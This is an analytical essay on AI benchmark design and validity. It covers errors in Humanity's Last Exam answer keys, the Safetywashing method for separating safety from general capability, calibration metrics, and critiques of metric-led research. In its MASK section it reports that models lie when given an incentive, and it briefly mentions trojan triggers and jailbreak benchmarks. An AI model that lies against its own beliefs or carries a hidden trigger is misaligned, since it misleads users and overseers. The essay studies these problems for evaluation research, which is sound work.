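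HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and one of its agents. About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms and which is probably not a gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, and released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

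The HLE team ran its own review and added the results to its paper. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and on 15.4% of questions overall. If one dissenting expert is enough to mark a question as disputed, the 18% becomes 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Disagreement does not prove that the key is wrong. But if it were wrong on all of the disputed 15.4%, and no well-informed model gave the same wrong answers, HLE's real ceiling would be about 85%, and a score of 74.2% would be much closer to saturation than it looks.

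In the 2024 interview, Hendrycks had already wondered how many of the answers in GPQA, a set of science questions built by others, were wrong. He also complained that its roughly 500 questions were too few. HLE fixed the problem of size but made no clear progress on wrong answers.

### Updating a benchmark that should not need updates

HLE has changed repeatedly, despite the post's advice against updates. The *Humanity's Last Exam* paper first described 3,000 questions, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* has 2,700, and the May 2025 revision has 2,500. Some changes removed questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale AI used models with search to find possible examples of such questions, checked them by hand, and replaced some of the deleted ones from a reserve pool. After the audit, the makers announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they would update regularly in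 response to criticism.

They have since issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes it in the company's current index and lists the original HLE, released less than two years earlier, as a legacy test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, so it has far less room for improvement than the original did.

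The revisions were worth the loss of comparability. Leaving wrong answers in place keeps scores comparable, but scores near the top then measure agreement with the mistakes. Giving the revised set its own name, HLE-Diamond, also limits the harm, since readers can see that its scores are not HLE scores. The early changes of size were more confusing because all the versions had nearly the same name. Checking more answers before release would have avoided much of the problem, but it would have taken far more expert time.

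### Making the score stricter instead of the questions harder

A designer can create room for improvement by demanding more from each answer instead of writing harder questions. Google did this in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, whose 544 questions are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) arranged the questions in families of four close variants. They chose each family's original question to be simple, relatable and surprising when a leading model gets it wrong.

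On a single try, the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, which would normally mean that the benchmark was saturated from the start. When Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful because it separates models that looked almost identical, and because someone who relies on a model every day will run into its occasional failures.

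Like HLE, this benchmark selects for questions that models get wrong, so it could also collect questions with incorrect answer keys. But anyone can count mugs, so a mistake in the key is much easier to spot than one about virology. Its weakness is that it covers a narrower range of what models find hard. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so further gains may mostly reflect better visual perception.

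### Variety as a defense against gaming

Hendrycks and Woodside's main defense against gaming is to build in many real sources of variation, such as different writers, environments or types of attack, so that a method that exploits one quirk gains little on the rest of the benchmark. They warn designers not to mistake quantity for variety. A program that writes equations of the form ax + b = c with random numbers can produce endless problems, but one short procedure solves them all. Hendrycks and Woodside count a randomly chosen coefficient as one dimension of variation, not infinitely many. Handwritten word problems vary in what they ask, how they describe it and which ideas the solution needs.

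MATH is a good example of the handwritten kind. Many people wrote its competition problems, which range from algebra to geometry and number theory. Companies still found ways to prepare for it. Hendrycks attributed the gains of 2023 and 2024 to synthetic data, which developers generated specifically to improve mathematical problem solving. Models also trained on the 7,500 MATH problems set aside for training. The podcast's host had noticed GPT-4 putting its final answer in a box, as MATH requires, and Hendrycks replied that it had probably learned this from the training problems. He considers such training legitimate.

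Some of the rise in MATH scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the format. Familiarity can't explain most of the rise, because later models went on to do research mathematics, including the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Kelly and colleagues mention. Developers could still aim at the test, but because its problems were varied, the practical way to do so was to make models better at mathematics.

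Variety offers less protection against memorization, since a model that has memorized the answers can score well however diverse the questions are. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Hendrycks gave two reasons to doubt that leading models had memorized MMLU. If they had, their scores would be higher, and the subjects that were hard for earlier models, such as professional law, would no longer be the hard ones. This is good evidence against wholesale memorization but not partial memorization, because a model that had memorized a tenth of the questions in every subject would still do worst in law. A better check is to write new questions of the same type. Hendrycks recalled that Scale AI had done this for an arithmetic benchmark and found that a few models' scores dropped, while most were fine.

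For other forms of gaming, the post relies on peer reviewers, who may notice that a method exploits a peculiarity of the benchmark. If they miss it, the benchmark's makers can set a better example with their own research. This made sense when most results appeared in academic papers, but companies now announce many scores without peer review. For HLE, Hendrycks planned to keep some of the questions private to deter companies from "juicing their numbers", a precaution the post does not mention. This makes the benchmark harder to use, because outside researchers can't run the private questions or check them for wrong answers.

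## Relevance to safety and the case against benchmark-led research

A benchmark can be clear, easy to run and hard to game, yet still measure the wrong thing. In safety research, that is often general capabilities, the broad knowledge and reasoning that raise scores on most tests. Hendrycks and Woodside's post has no rule about this, although SafeBench later required entrants to separate safety from general capabilities.

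In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, Hendrycks (2023) said that a researcher can easily write a safety paper by training a model on ten times as much data and reporting its higher score on a safety metric as progress. But the score would have risen anyway as companies built larger models. Hendrycks wants researchers to report a measure of general capabilities next to the safety metric and show that they are not just "riding the trend line". Suppose that, among existing models, every ten points of capability come with five points of safety. A method that adds ten points of capability and five of safety only follows the trend, while one that adds five points of safety and no capability beats it.

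The talk's main example is truthfulness, which Hendrycks splits into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An honest model asserts what it believes, even if it is mistaken. Accuracy is already the main goal of machine learning, so researchers can pass off ordinary work as safety work by calling it truthfulness. Hendrycks considers it better to work on detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, because a better detector does not make the model better at writing code.

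### How the test works

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this advice into a measurement. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper, whose title is a word for presenting gains in general capabilities as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on a set of capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH.
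2. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of these scores that spreads the models out the most. Each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score.
3. Arrange the safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores.

The main analysis covers 26 open chat models, and a separate one covers 27 base models, which have not had chat training. Among the chat models, the first component accounts for 70.8% of the variation in scores on the twelve benchmarks, so one number summarizes them fairly well. The capabilities scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

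Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%.

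They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The threshold is a judgment call, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. By a standard approximation, a measured 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 69%. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

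### Hendrycks's own benchmarks

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capabilities. Hendrycks helped create several of those in the study, with very different results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying photographs that fooled earlier networks | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
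| HarmBench, with jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Machiavelli | Behaving less harmfully in text games | −49.9% |
| WMDP | Knowing less about weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For ImageNet-A, which tests image classifiers, the capability measure is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The near-perfect correlation between the two suggests a problem with the advice to remove whatever current systems have solved. Removing those examples gives a benchmark room for improvement without making it measure anything new. ImageNet-A's designers kept photographs that an existing network got wrong. This made the test harder, but better networks did well on it for the same reasons they did well on other tests. ANLI, a language test built with a similar filter, has a correlation of 81.5% with its capability measure.

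ETHICS correlates with the capabilities score about as strongly as MMLU does (83.2%), even though MMLU is one of the tests that make up that score. The five parts of ETHICS have lower correlations, from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for those about utilitarianism. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each part and keeps what they share, which here seems to be general ability. The post's advice to report a single average can therefore make a safety benchmark less distinct from a capabilities benchmark.

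Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while Machiavelli measures how a model tends to behave. The negative figure for Machiavelli means that more capable models behaved somewhat worse. But the models' Machiavelli scores barely differed, so small gaps determined their ranking.

WMDP correlates negatively with general capabilities because Ren and colleagues invert its accuracy scores. The benchmark consists of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone cause mass harm. More capable models answer more of them correctly, but Ren and colleagues treat ignorance as safer here, so those models score worse. WMDP is still as closely tied to general capabilities as ETHICS is. It resists safetywashing because a company that builds a larger model will see its score get worse. An inverted MMLU would pass the same test, even though not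 knowing history doesn't make a model safer, so a designer can't tell from the correlation which direction is safe.

### Two ways to score calibration

The choice of metric can decide whether a benchmark measures safety or capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, then

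Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy and shrinks as p approaches 1. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time. The second model has the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.24, even though it is overconfident and the first model is perfectly calibrated.

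On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. The root-mean-square calibration error, which drops the second term, had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The contrast was weaker on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, above Ren and colleagues' threshold.

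They prefer metrics that exclude capability by design to rules about how to use a metric, because researchers ignore such rules once a benchmark is popular. For instance, later work dropped ImageNet-C's relative metric. They recommend that designers report the capabilities correlation of new safety benchmarks and look for safety properties with a low one, and that companies not claim safety gains that come only from greater capability. They also want researchers to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

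### What the correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues concede that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero.

A high correlation with capability is also hard to interpret. *Safetywashing* advises safety researchers to leave problems with a high correlation alone, since more capable models will probably solve them. But a property can improve with capability and still matter a great deal. If a new model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the old one but has ten times as many users, it gives five times as much dangerous advice. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adds that a high correlation may only mean that the benchmark doesn't measure the property it is named after. The post exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached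 some level of ability and are not supposed to be optimized.

One reader objected online that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. A co-author of the paper agreed that the figures show no causal link and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first guess at which problems will persist. The co-author thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways.

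Larger models originally did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because they repeated more of what people wrote online, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.2%. The companion post predicts a similar reversal for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the correlation was −66.8%. It also says that the ideal training method would make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability, so a high correlation can be a sign that safety research has succeeded.

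Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much a safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends on the choice of models and metric. They tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. On the same 20 models, a metric that also gave credit for catching unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71. R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a more basic flaw, because a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

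### MASK

MASK, a later benchmark from CAIS and Scale AI, tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy, as Hendrycks suggested in the talk. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that would be more persuasive with a false figure. They then ask it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private.

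Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten models in the paper's main ranking, lied in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. *Safetywashing* recommends using a capabilities score instead of computing power, but the two correlations test much the same thing.

The scoring may explain part of the negative result. The honesty score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, and a model can't lie where it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model and a large one each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a belief. If the small model has beliefs in half of the cases and the large one in 90%, their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, though they are equally prone to lying. AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behavior that Hendrycks also helped create, has a similar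 weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

Other evidence supports the main claim that safety does not simply come with scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than scaling alone would predict.

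### Whether the test fits the claim

The capabilities correlation checks one part of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can validly measure general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything.

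They find the contents of real benchmarks almost as arbitrary. ImageNet's categories come from a dictionary-like database that linguists built for other purposes, and about 45% of its images come from the United States, but only roughly 1% each from China and India. GLUE's designers surveyed colleagues for ideas and discarded many of the 30 proposals for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend similar criteria when they tell designers to choose tasks on which models score low at first and to look for data online. Those criteria help a benchmark attract users but do nothing to ensure that it represents the ability it is named for.

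Raji and colleagues also worry that benchmarks narrow research, as when the goal of winning at chess led the field in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through long sequences of moves and neglect other problems. They repeat the objection to averaging that 80% accuracy may be fine for identifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They accept benchmarks for specific, practical tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as audits, analysis of individual errors and tests that remove one component of a system at a time. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) continues this criticism and calls for metrics that researchers keep refining, which conflicts with the CAIS advice that benchmarks should not need updates.

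*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 of them, or 81%, test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Just two test for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, since a designer can't write a fixed set of questions about a danger nobody has thought of. The imbalance is a good reason to combine benchmarks with open-ended testing, but not to abandon them.

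Their other main finding, which is more damaging, is that 79% of the benchmarks report a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only result. Engineers usually estimate risk from both the likelihood of a failure and its severity, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A simple failure rate makes a model that is rude in 2% of its answers look worse than one that gives usable weapons instructions in 1%. Hendrycks and Woodside's preference for accuracy and a single number encourages this kind of scoring.

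The Center for AI Safety post partly anticipates these objections. It warns that solving a benchmark does not solve the underlying problem, and recommends that once a benchmark is solved, researchers build new ones to expose what it missed. This reply works if the gaps show up before anyone relies on the scores, which is harder to guarantee for a safety test than for an image classification test.

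### Metrics and theory

A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 overview, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, raised a more radical objection. The reader argued that a field led by metrics reduces AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior, and that people need theory to understand why a system works and so notice dangers that no benchmark covers. Woodside replied, in a comment that Hendrycks did not review, that usable theory would give stronger guarantees, but that mathematical theory had contributed little to deep learning and probably would not do better on safety. The reader answered that researchers had predicted some failures from theory before seeing them in real systems, and that plenty of people were already doing the engineering.

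*Safetywashing* takes a harder line than Woodside, calling alignment theory (long chains of verbal argument about how AI systems will behave) a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Its results partly support this, since people have made similar verbal arguments for tests with very different correlations, such as ImageNet-A and the jailbreak tests.

But measurement also depends on concepts. MASK exists because somebody distinguished honesty from truthfulness, and *Safetywashing* lists an argument based on that distinction among its "dubious intuitive arguments". Hendrycks's interest in trojans comes partly from a theoretical worry that an AI system might behave well until it has a chance to do harm. In both cases, researchers drew on theory to decide what to measure, then used a benchmark to find out whether current models had the problem.

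### The case that benchmarks worked

Moritz Hardt, a researcher who studies benchmarks, defends them in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, while granting that the complaints about narrow goals, gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world are all true. Yet ImageNet supported nearly a decade of real progress in image recognition. Hardt calls this an observation made in hindsight, not a scientific lesson, and looks for an explanation in what benchmarks measure reliably.

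The explanation is that the better of two models usually stays ahead on new data, even when their accuracy changes a lot. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that they made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence for Hendrycks and Woodside's view of ImageNet as a microcosm, because the methods that won there were better in general, not just at recognizing dog breeds.

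Hardt thinks the defense is weaker for language models. They train on much of the internet, so a model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Training every model on the same practice material before testing can correct for this. Benchmarks that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding a weak model to some popular ones can change the order of the top models. A plain average like MMLU's does not have this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the others' averages. The capabilities score in *Safetywashing* can have it, because the rescaling and weights depend on which models are included.

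A researcher choosing between two methods needs only stable rankings, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs absolute scores, and Hardt's evidence is that these do not transfer. Even the rankings are less dependable in safety. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three agent benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge's measure of how often a model identifies harmless records as safe. The two benchmarks test different behaviors, so both rankings may be right, but neither is a general ranking of safety.
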